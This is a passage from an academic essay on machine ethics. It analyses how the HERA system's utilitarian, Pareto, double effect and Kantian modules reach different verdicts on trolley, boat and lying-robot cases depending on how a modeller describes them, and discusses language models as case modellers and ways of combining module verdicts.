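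This result depends on one line of the description, which lists the deaths as a cause of cures. If the modeller had entered all 50 cures as direct effects of the treatment, the same rule would permit Gamma, since cures outnumber deaths by 20. But leaving out the line would be a factual mistake about the transplants, and any ethical theory can give the wrong verdict when the facts are wrong.

Other inputs are harder to defend as plain facts. One rule, based on codes of conduct, forbids any action that causes an event called `kill`. It forbids all three treatments because the modeller uses the name `kill` whenever a treatment leads to patients' deaths. Someone who thinks doctors do not kill the patients who die in a risky trial would choose another name, and the rule would permit all three. The rule also leaves out the word "intentional", which was the hard part of the earlier prohibition.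 Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their framework so far handles intention only implicitly.

Their version of Kant's formula of humanity depends on a list of the action's aims, which the modeller enters by hand. It forbids an action that causes any event involving people that is not on the list. The doctor aims only to cure, so the rule forbids all three treatments. It would also forbid a safe treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged. If the modeller added the deaths and the unchanged patients to the doctor's aims, the rule would permit all of these treatments, even though the doctor would then want some patients to die instead of regretting their deaths.

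The framework lets the program trace causes and makes the remaining moral assumptions easier to find. But the modeller still chooses the names of events, the aims, the weights and the theory of the good. For example, replacing helpfulness with the right to life changes the double effect verdict on Alpha from impermissible to permissible.

### What a death avoided is worth

The verdict of HERA's double effect module depends on the value assigned to avoided deaths. In the trolley case, Lindner and colleagues give the deaths −1 and −5 and the avoided deaths +1 and +5. A modeller could instead give avoided deaths 0, on the grounds that people who go on living are no better off than they were before.

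Lindner and colleagues do not try this, but the results follow from their definitions. The table below shows the results of making the same change in all three of their cases. Mr. Smith's health therefore also counts as 0, because it is treated as the avoidance of ill health.

| Case | Total for acting | Total for refraining | Utilitarian verdict on acting | Double effect, original numbers | Double effect, with zeros |
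|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | −1 | −5 | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Boat | −1 | −4 | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Lying robot | −1 | −5 | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The utilitarian and Pareto verdicts stay the same. Under double effect, the bystander at the switch no longer intends anything with positive utility, because the survival of the five is worth 0. The action also fails the condition that its direct consequences add up to more than zero, since they now total −1.

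The lie is still forbidden, but for different reasons. With the original numbers, it fails because the false belief is a bad means to good health. When health is given a value of 0, it no longer counts as a good consequence, so the lie passes the condition against bad means and fails the same two conditions as the switch. IMMANUEL's explanation could no longer be that the lie uses a bad means, even though the robot, the lie and Mr. Smith are unchanged.

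The utilitarian module's verdict does not change, because the module only compares totals. The comparison depends on the difference in utility between each death happening and not happening, which falls from 10 to 5 for the five and from 2 to 1 for the one. Halving both differences leaves the better option unchanged. The double effect conditions, however, depend on whether a utility is above or below zero, so they need a meaningful zero, as a prioritarian formula does.

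A defender of HERA could say that +5 is correct, because people who accept double effect have always counted saving a life as a good effect. That seems right, but then the module should include this as a rule. At present the modeller can remove the good effect without noticing.

HERA can assign probabilities to alternative models of a case, so it could at least show users when a verdict depends on the description. If the two versions of the trolley case each had a probability of 0.5, the probability that throwing the switch is permissible would be 1 under the utilitarian principle and 0.5 under double effect. Lindner and colleagues plan to extend this feature to uncertainty about causes and intentions. They also list the need to build models by hand as a limitation of their approach.

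### Whom the throw affects

The Kantian module's verdict can depend on whether the modeller lists an act, or only its consequences, as affecting someone. Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss the overloaded boat, but their definitions can be applied to HERA's model of it, assuming the crew's goal is the survival of the three other passengers. Under Reading 1, the crew treat the big man as a means if something that affects him helps bring about that goal.

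When a crew throw a man overboard to save the other passengers, the module's verdict depends on what the modeller lists as affecting him, even though the crew's act is the same. If the modeller lists the throw itself, the module forbids it, because the throw saves the others and so treats him as a means to a goal that does nothing for him. If the modeller lists only his death, the module permits the throw, because his death saves nobody and he would have drowned anyway, so the crew do not treat him as a means.

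The stricter Reading 2 also permits the throw if the description lists only the death, because the death is not a but-for consequence of the throw. Reading 2 would then forbid turning the trolley onto the sidetrack but allow the crew to throw a man into the sea, and most people would give the opposite verdicts.

The trolley verdict depends just as much on how the case is described. Reading 1 permits throwing the switch only because Lindner and Bentzen list the survival or death of the person on the sidetrack, but not the act of throwing the switch, as affecting that person. If a modeller listed the act too, Reading 1 would forbid it, and the two readings would agree.

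Lindner and Bentzen's examples do not settle which entries are correct. Lindner and Bentzen list the act itself as affecting someone in the suicide, amputation and false promise cases, but only consequences in the trolley, flowers and drowning cases. It would be reasonable to list an act whenever the agent does it *to* somebody. Reading 1 would then forbid the crew to throw the man, since they do something to him, and permit the bystander to move the switch, since that is not done to anyone. Both verdicts are plausible. However, deciding whether an agent does something to a person is close to deciding whether the agent uses that person, which is what the module is supposed to work out.

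### Relevant descriptions

Kant scholars have long discussed a more general version of this difficulty, the problem of relevant descriptions. Every act has many true descriptions, and its maxim may pass Kant's test under one description and fail under another. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that the test was useless without some account of which description to use.

Olson gives the example of redescribing Karli's murder of Jan as "karli destroys a collection of cells". This is true, but the maxim might then pass the universal law test, because Olson's proof in the murder case depends on the universal law putting Karli's own life in danger. If everyone who wanted a job destroyed a collection of cells, they could do it by scratching an arm, and Karli would be safe.

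O'Neill responds that a maxim is the principle that guides the agent, not just any true description of the act. Karli wants to get rid of a rival, and cells play no part in her plan, so the evasive description is not her maxim. But people can deceive themselves about their plans. A crew member might sincerely think of the throw as "lightening the boat", which does not mention the man.

Barbara Herman's answer deals better with the crew member. She argues that people need "rules of moral salience", learned as they grow up, which direct their attention to features such as injury or deception. These rules make sure that the injury appears in the maxim before anyone tests it, but they do not determine whether the act is wrong. On this account, the crew member has gone wrong before applying the categorical imperative.

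If Herman is right, a Kantian module can be faithful and still need a morally competent person to write its input, because human Kantians also need moral perception before they can apply the test. But the module then only applies the test, and the modeller has to supply the moral perception. Designers could move some of this work into software by requiring the modeller to answer fixed questions, such as whether the act injures, deceives or coerces anyone. That would probably have put the throw on the list, though McDowell would expect any fixed set of questions to miss something eventually.

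One test of whether an input depends on a moral judgment is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still fill it in differently. They could not reasonably disagree about whether Gamma's cures depend on organs from patients who die, but they could disagree about whether those deaths are killings, whether survival counts as +5 or 0, and whether the throw itself affects the man or only his death does.

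### Language models as modellers

Researchers have started using language models to write formal descriptions, which would save the modeller a lot of work. The moral choices in those descriptions then depend partly on the language model and partly on whoever writes its instructions.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Google's Gemma-4 31B to find ethical dilemmas in a text and encode them for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The model is instructed to make the two duties in each dilemma mutually exclusive when possible, for instance by encoding them as a statement and its negation. Z3 can then confirm that the encoded duties conflict, but not that they conflict in the original story. Amy's answer to the Heinz dilemma, that Heinz should look for a loan, would be hard to represent if the encoding makes "steal" and "do not steal" the only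 possibilities.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) prompts a language model to describe each action's consequences in at most two sentences and to turn a value into a precept for the case. The length limit means the model has to select which consequences to include. The precept must not mention specific participants, which suits a Kantian better than a care ethicist like Held.

*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) comes closer to what Berreby and colleagues' action model requires, though it is not about ethics. A language model turns a story into a record of events and changing facts, written for the same kind of logic program. If the program answers a question wrongly, the system learns a missing piece of common sense from the correct answer. This could work well for the facts of a case, such as whether the man was on the boat. It would be much less suited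 to deciding whether the crew used him, because there may be no agreed answer to learn from.

People can also check what the language model writes. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model turns broad principles such as beneficence into rules for a particular context, and users refine the rules before a planner applies them. The paper gives a good reason for involving users: interpreting ethical principles is often controversial.

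No one seems to have published an error rate for language models that write moral case descriptions. The closest evidence comes from other fields. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that translation into logic was the main bottleneck, and that the translations remained incomplete or incorrect even when the models were instructed to state their assumptions. Language models often judged that a conclusion followed when a logic solver found that it did not, because the formal version lacked an assumption that the models had supplied without stating it. A language model describing a case for HERA could similarly leave out the assumption that survival is a positive good.

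Automatic checks catch only some of these problems. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), which studies general logical reasoning, discards translations that contradict themselves or leave the answer ambiguous, but warns that a translation can run correctly and still have the wrong meaning. Both versions of the trolley case would pass this check because each is consistent and gives a definite verdict. Translation errors can also affect research findings. *Incoherent by Design?* uses Gemini-based agents and human annotators to translate language models' moral answers into logic, then checks pairs of them for contradictions. A bad translation could introduce a false contradiction or hide a real one.

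*Discerning What Matters* (2025) tests the skill Herman describes more directly. It gives language models a short story and asks them to list up to five morally relevant features, with weights that add up to 100, and any further information that would matter. A model that did this well would be a better modeller than one that only wrote valid logic, though someone would still have to judge which features it should have found.

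Even a very low error rate would not show that HERA's verdicts were stable, because neither value for the five survivors is a translation error. Researchers could measure stability by having several people and language models describe the same stories, running every module on each description and counting how often the verdict changed. They would need to report the results separately for each module, because a change to the trolley description can reverse the double effect verdict without changing the utilitarian one.

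## What disagreement between theory modules can show

Two modules can give different verdicts because of how a case was modelled, even if the theories they are named after agree. For example, a modeller can reverse HERA's double effect verdict on the trolley case by changing the value of an avoided death, without anyone changing their view of double effect. Someone therefore has to find the source of a disagreement before a robot can use it.

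Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for building several principles into one robot. More people may accept a plan if it satisfies several principles. When the principles conflict, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think. Designers can also create robots with different personalities by giving them different moral views.

### Whether passing more principles means wider acceptance

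Showing that an act passes a second principle helps only if it persuades people whom the first did not. HERA's Pareto principle adds no such support to its utilitarian one. If one option dominates another, it does better in some way and worse in none, so its total utility must be higher. Nothing can therefore dominate the option with the highest total. *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) points out that any act that utilitarianism permits is also Pareto permissible. If a robot reports that throwing the switch passes the utilitarian test, adding that it also passes the Pareto test gives no new information.

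People may also dislike an act they consider permissible. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found that people generally thought it permissible for a human to sacrifice one person for several, but blamed the human more for doing this than for doing nothing.

The robot's appearance also seems to affect how people assign blame. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) describe an online study in which people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more if it failed to redirect a runaway train, but blamed humans and humanoid robots more if they did redirect it. None of HERA's principles takes the robot's appearance as an input. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect different decisions from robots than from humans.

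Researchers could test the claim about acceptance by asking people which acts they would accept from a robot. They could then check whether the number of principles an act passes predicts the answers better than any single principle does.

### Whether conflict is a sign of a hard case

There is some evidence that HERA's principles conflict in cases that people find difficult. Kuhnert and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three pairs of dilemmas and chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming that the aim was to save lives. Two of the dilemmas were the trolley and the overloaded boat. In the third, doctors can treat a pregnant woman, which saves her triplets but kills her, or leave her untreated, which saves only her.

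In the trolley and pregnancy cases, the utilitarian principle requires acting, while the Pareto principle permits either option. In the boat case, both principles require throwing the man overboard. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore predicted that people would find the boat easier:

| Pair | Chose the first as harder | Chose the second as harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy or trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy or boat | 38 | 22 |
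| Trolley or boat | 44 | 16 |

The results fit the prediction, but Lindner and colleagues overstate them when they write that the two principles disagree in exactly the cases people rate as difficult. The boat dilemma was the only one in the experiment on which the principles agree. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38–22 split as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052. Participants also rated the difficulty of the dilemma they had chosen from 0 to 100, and the average ratings did not differ significantly. *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), a conference abstract, reports the same comparisons, but it seems to describe the same experiment, not a replication.

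The results also have a simpler explanation. The big man on the boat dies whatever the crew do, so people may find the decision easier because throwing him overboard causes no additional death. This could be true even if they feel no conflict between principles in the other two cases.

These principles can also conflict in an easy case. Suppose a bystander can save five people by breaking a vase. The utilitarian principle forbids doing nothing, but the Pareto principle permits it because doing nothing keeps the vase intact. The two principles give the same pattern of verdicts in the trolley case, and a robot that hesitated whenever they conflicted would also hesitate over the vase.

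Hesitating may also have a drawback. Wächter and Lindner mention an earlier study in which a robot explained its decision in a trolley case while appearing either certain or uncertain. Among participants who did not already know the dilemma, those who saw the uncertain robot blamed it more. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, a pilot study with 80 participants, the researchers had expected people to find a human-like robot warmer, more competent and more moral if it expressed uncertainty. An uncertain robot may still be more honest, but its designers can't assume people will appreciate this.

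### Robots with different moral personalities

Wächter and Lindner's own experiment suggests that people do care about a robot's moral outlook. Thirty students talked with HERA's robot, IMMANUEL, which told them about decisions its robotic "colleagues" had made:

- whether to divert a runaway train from four miners towards one
- whether to lie to Mr. Smith about the junkyard
- whether to return 10 euros that a cashier had handed over by mistake, or donate the money to an orphanage
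- whether to let a child watch a movie that the child's parent had forbidden

The students used an 11-point scale to rate how much blame each colleague deserved. Wächter and Lindner conclude that a utilitarian robot attracts the most blame, especially in everyday dilemmas, and suggest that companion robots should probably follow rules or values instead.

However, the researchers scripted these decisions and a hidden experimenter operated IMMANUEL, so no module made any of them. The study therefore shows how people react to choices that a utilitarian might make, not how they would react to a robot running HERA's utilitarian module.

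This matters because a module may not produce the personality its name suggests. A family might choose a Kantian robot for Mr. Smith because they want it to be honest, but HERA's Kantian module permits the lie about the junkyard. A robot that followed only the Pareto principle would show hardly any personality in the trolley case, since the principle permits both options.

### Four sources of disagreement

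Two modules can disagree for any of these reasons:

- **The theories differ.** People who hold them would disagree about the act even if they agreed on all the facts and the programs were perfect.
- **The versions differ.** The modules use different forms of a theory, such as act and rule utilitarianism.
- **The formalizations differ.** The modules are meant to express the same version, but their logic or causal tests treat the case differently.
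- **The descriptions differ.** The modellers have entered different facts or values, or the modules use different parts of the description.

To find the source, one can change a single component and keep the rest fixed, which Berreby and colleagues designed their four separate models to allow. In the trolley case, each kind of change can alter a verdict:

| What changes | From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
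| Theory | Utilitarian principle | Pareto principle | Refraining goes from forbidden to permissible |
| Version | Kant, Reading 1 | Kant, Reading 2 | Throwing the switch goes from permissible to forbidden |
| Formalization | HERA's double effect | Bonnemains and colleagues' double effect | Refraining goes from not applicable to unacceptable |
| Description | Avoided deaths count as good | Avoided deaths count as 0 | Double effect goes from permitting the switch to forbidding it |

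HERA's utilitarian, Pareto and double effect principles all permit throwing the switch, as does Reading 1 of Kant's humanity formula, but Reading 2 forbids it. Whether "Kant" and "utilitarianism" conflict over this act therefore depends on which reading the modeller chose. If the modeller chose Reading 2, a user who saw only the labels would think the two theories disagree, when the disagreement comes from how Kant's formula was read.

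Comparing the double effect modules needs more care because the two systems also describe the case differently. In HERA's model, the five die if the bystander does not throw the switch, but refraining causes nothing. Bonnemains and colleagues treat doing nothing as a decision that leads to the trolley hitting five people, and they reject that decision because five deaths are out of proportion to saving one life.

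One could try to make HERA agree by changing its equation from `five die := not throw` to `five die := refrain`, but HERA would then forbid both refraining and throwing the switch. The same people die under each option as before, but refraining now causes the five deaths, so HERA forbids it. To check whether the throw saves the five, the program removes the throw without replacing it with refraining. The five survive when neither action occurs, so HERA does not count the throw as saving them and forbids it too.

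No other equation would solve the problem, because the five would have to both die and survive if the bystander neither threw the switch nor refrained. They must die in that situation for the throw to save them, and survive in it for refraining to kill them. A modeller could match Bonnemains and colleagues' verdicts by giving refraining itself a negative utility, but HERA would then reject refraining because the act is bad, not because its harm is disproportionate. No change to the description would give HERA both their verdicts and their reasons, so the disagreement comes from the formalization.

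Changing one component at a time can still miss combinations. The two Kantian readings disagree only if the modeller doesn't list moving the switch as something that affects the person on the sidetrack. Two readings and two descriptions give four combinations to run, and three of them forbid throwing the switch.

More information can also help identify the source of a disagreement. In HERA's cake example, the utilitarian and double effect principles give different probabilities that baking is permissible after people praise a cake, but both give 0.80 once people also condemn a death. The Pareto principle gives 0.90 at first and 0.96 after the condemnation. Most of the gap came from what the robot did not yet know, rather than from a lasting disagreement between the principles.

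### Comparing disagreement within and between labels

If modules named after the same theory disagree as often as modules named after different theories, users can infer very little about a module's verdicts from its name. One can measure this by taking every pair of modules that both give a definite verdict on an act and counting the pairs with opposite verdicts, separately for modules with the same name (within a label) and modules with different names (between labels).

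The table below compares verdicts between labels and within a label for HERA's three cases. The first comparison uses the published utilitarian, Pareto and double effect verdicts, excluding "not applicable", and the second uses the two Kantian readings. Lindner and Bentzen give Kantian verdicts only for the trolley case, so the other Kantian verdicts are derived from their definitions.

| Act | Opposite verdicts between labels | Opposite verdicts between the Kantian readings |
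|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw switch | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Trolley: refrain | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Boat: throw man | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Boat: refrain | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Robot: lie | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Robot: refrain | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 |

Overall, modules with different labels disagree about twice as often as the two Kantian readings do, so the labels carry some information. But the sample is tiny, and the pattern reverses for throwing the switch.

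The count also depends on how the case is described. If it includes pairs of a Kantian reading and one of the other principles, the total number of disagreements between labels is 17 of 42 when the modeller of the boat case lists only the big man's death as affecting him. If the modeller also lists the throw, both Kantian readings forbid throwing him, and this one added entry raises the total by six, to 23 of 42.

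Berreby and colleagues' three experimental treatments allow comparisons between versions of the same named theory. Replacing helpfulness with the right to life as the theory of the good reverses the act utilitarian verdict for two of the three treatments, the double effect verdict for one and the Kantian verdict for none, a total of 3 reversals in 9 verdicts. Under either theory of the good, the three modules give opposite verdicts in 4 of 9 pairwise comparisons.

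The utilitarian modules differ more from one another than from modules with other labels. The two act utilitarian modules disagree about two of the three treatments. The act and rule utilitarian modules also disagree about two of the three, whichever theory of the good they share. The Kantian module looks much more stable, but only because it doesn't use the ratings of good and bad and forbids all three treatments.

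Bonnemains and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of decisions on which two frameworks give the same judgement. In the two trolley cases they describe in full, their consequentialist and deontological modules agree on 1 decision out of 4, the deontological and double effect modules on 2, and the consequentialist and double effect modules on 3. They explain that double effect is close to both of the others because it contains a deontological rule and a rule about proportionality. This is plausible, but because they have only one module for each label, they cannot tell how much a different version of consequentialism would reduce the disagreement.

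The same check would be useful for panels of language models, such as the one Lee, Song and colleagues use to find contested cases. They could write a second Kantian persona in different words and count how often it disagreed with the first. If the two Kantian personas disagreed nearly as often as the Kantian and utilitarian personas do, the wording of the instructions would be a more likely source of the conflict than the theories.

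### Why agreement is weak confirmation

HERA's modules all use the same case description, which one person may have written, so when they all permit an act, they have not reached that conclusion independently. If the bystander could also have shouted a warning but the modeller left this option out, every module will assess the case without it, and their agreement will not reveal the omission.

Suppose that each module has an 80% chance of giving the right verdict when the model is accurate, and that the modules make mistakes independently. If the model is always accurate and three modules agree, there is about a 98% chance that they are right. If one model in ten contains a mistake that leads every module to the wrong verdict, that chance falls to about 81%.

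Under these assumptions, unanimity is even less reassuring with more modules. With seven modules, the number of principles listed for HERA, the chance is only about 65%. If the model were accurate, seven imperfect modules would usually produce at least one dissenting verdict, so complete agreement is a reason to suspect the model.

HERA is not unusual in this respect. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed several systems and found that their case studies either relied on very simple evidence gathering or assumed that an "oracle" supplied the information. The paper proposes giving a central ethical program several separate evidence-gathering components, each responsible for one ethical feature, mainly to divide up the practical problems. Separate sources of evidence would also make shared mistakes less likely. It would take less work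 to have two people describe the case independently. Agreement between modules would be stronger evidence if they used different descriptions.

### Combining the verdicts

A robot can ask people what to do when its modules conflict, but it will sometimes have to act before anyone answers. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest voting systems as one way to compare the modules' judgements.

The result of a vote among modules depends heavily on which modules are included. In the lying case, the utilitarian and Pareto principles permit the lie and double effect forbids it, so the vote is 2 to 1 in favor of lying. The Pareto verdict follows from the utilitarian one, and without it there is a tie. Including both Kantian readings makes the vote 4 to 1 in favor, even though Kant would almost certainly have rejected the lie. A designer could decide the result by adding more versions of whichever theory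 they preferred.

The philosopher William MacAskill has a more careful approach for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. When theories give comparable numbers, he recommends choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To calculate this for an option A, one multiplies how choiceworthy each theory considers A by one's confidence in that theory, and adds up the results:

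EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the confidence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. Unlike a simple vote, the method accounts for how much is at stake under each theory.

HERA doesn't supply all the numbers this requires. Its utilitarian module scores the lie 4 and refraining −5, but its double effect module only classifies the lie as forbidden. Suppose someone has 50% confidence in each theory and, for double effect, scores the lie −k and refraining 0. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then 2 − k/2, and that of refraining is −2.5. The robot should lie if k is below 9 and refrain if k is above 9, but HERA provides no value for k.

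The scale of the utilities is also a problem. If the modeller doubled every utility, all of HERA's verdicts would stay the same, but the threshold for k would rise from 9 to 18. The whole numbers work well enough for comparing options within one module, but they don't show how much one theory's loss matters compared with another's.

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning under Moral Uncertainty*, applied these ideas to agents that learn by trial and error, including in simulated trolley problems. Because a theory with larger numbers can dominate the expected value, they also developed voting methods that limit each theory's influence. These methods help with the problem of scale, but they take each theory's evaluations as given, so they don't help if the function labelled "deontology" misrepresents deontology.

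A user can be more confident in a theory than in the module named after it. Suppose Mr. Smith's daughter has 60% confidence in Kantian ethics, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that HERA's module gives the correct Kantian verdict on deceiving patients. If the module permits the lie, only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of her confidence supports lying. The other 0.48 she has in Kantian ethics counts against it, assuming that the theory must either permit or forbid the lie. If she entered 0.6 as the module's weight, she would count all of her confidence in Kantian ethics in favour of a lie that she thinks the theory probably forbids.

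People could estimate this second probability by comparing the module's judgments with those of Kantians on a range of cases. Until someone does, a combined score will look more precise than the evidence justifies.

### Using a conflict to find the feature behind it

Conflicts between simplified modules can still be useful because people can trace them to particular entries in the model. For example, Lindner and Bentzen note that utilitarianism and the principle of double effect would permit Bob to give Alice flowers to please Celia, while their Kantian module forbids it unless he also wants Alice to be happy.

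The conflict therefore depends on one entry in the list of Bob's goals. A robot could tell him this and ask whether he cares about Alice's happiness for her own sake. The question would be sensible even if the module were a poor interpretation of Kant. Lindner and Bentzen hope that people will use their formalization to compare the morally relevant features of different views and have better moral discussions.

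A program could look for such entries by searching for the smallest change to the description that would make the modules agree. In the lying case, the lie would no longer violate double effect if the false belief played no part in getting Mr. Smith to exercise. His daughter might reply that the lie would still be wrong, because he never agreed to be deceived. His consent would then be a feature that matters to her and is missing from the model.

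HERA's experiments with people offer some support for this use. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, the robot IMMANUEL first expressed uncertainty about whether a lie was permissible, then disagreed with the participant and asked for a justification. Participants who tended towards utilitarian judgments began more certain of their view than those who tended towards deontological ones, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the robot can help some people reflect on their own moral views.

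The conversation may well have made participants think, but the modules may not be the reason. Participants might have reflected just as much if a person, or a robot with no ethical theories, had disagreed with them and asked for their reasons. A better test would compare IMMANUEL with a robot that disagreed just as often but could not say which feature of the case caused the disagreement. If people who talked to IMMANUEL were better at explaining what their own view depended on, the modules would have helped.

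A conflict can also be a reason to look for another option. *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas* proposes using AI planning, in which a program searches for sequences of actions, to generate responses that do not simply follow a utilitarian or deontological principle. For Mr. Smith, such a program might suggest inviting a friend to exercise with him. HERA's modules could check this new plan but could not have generated it, because they assess only the options the modeller has listed.
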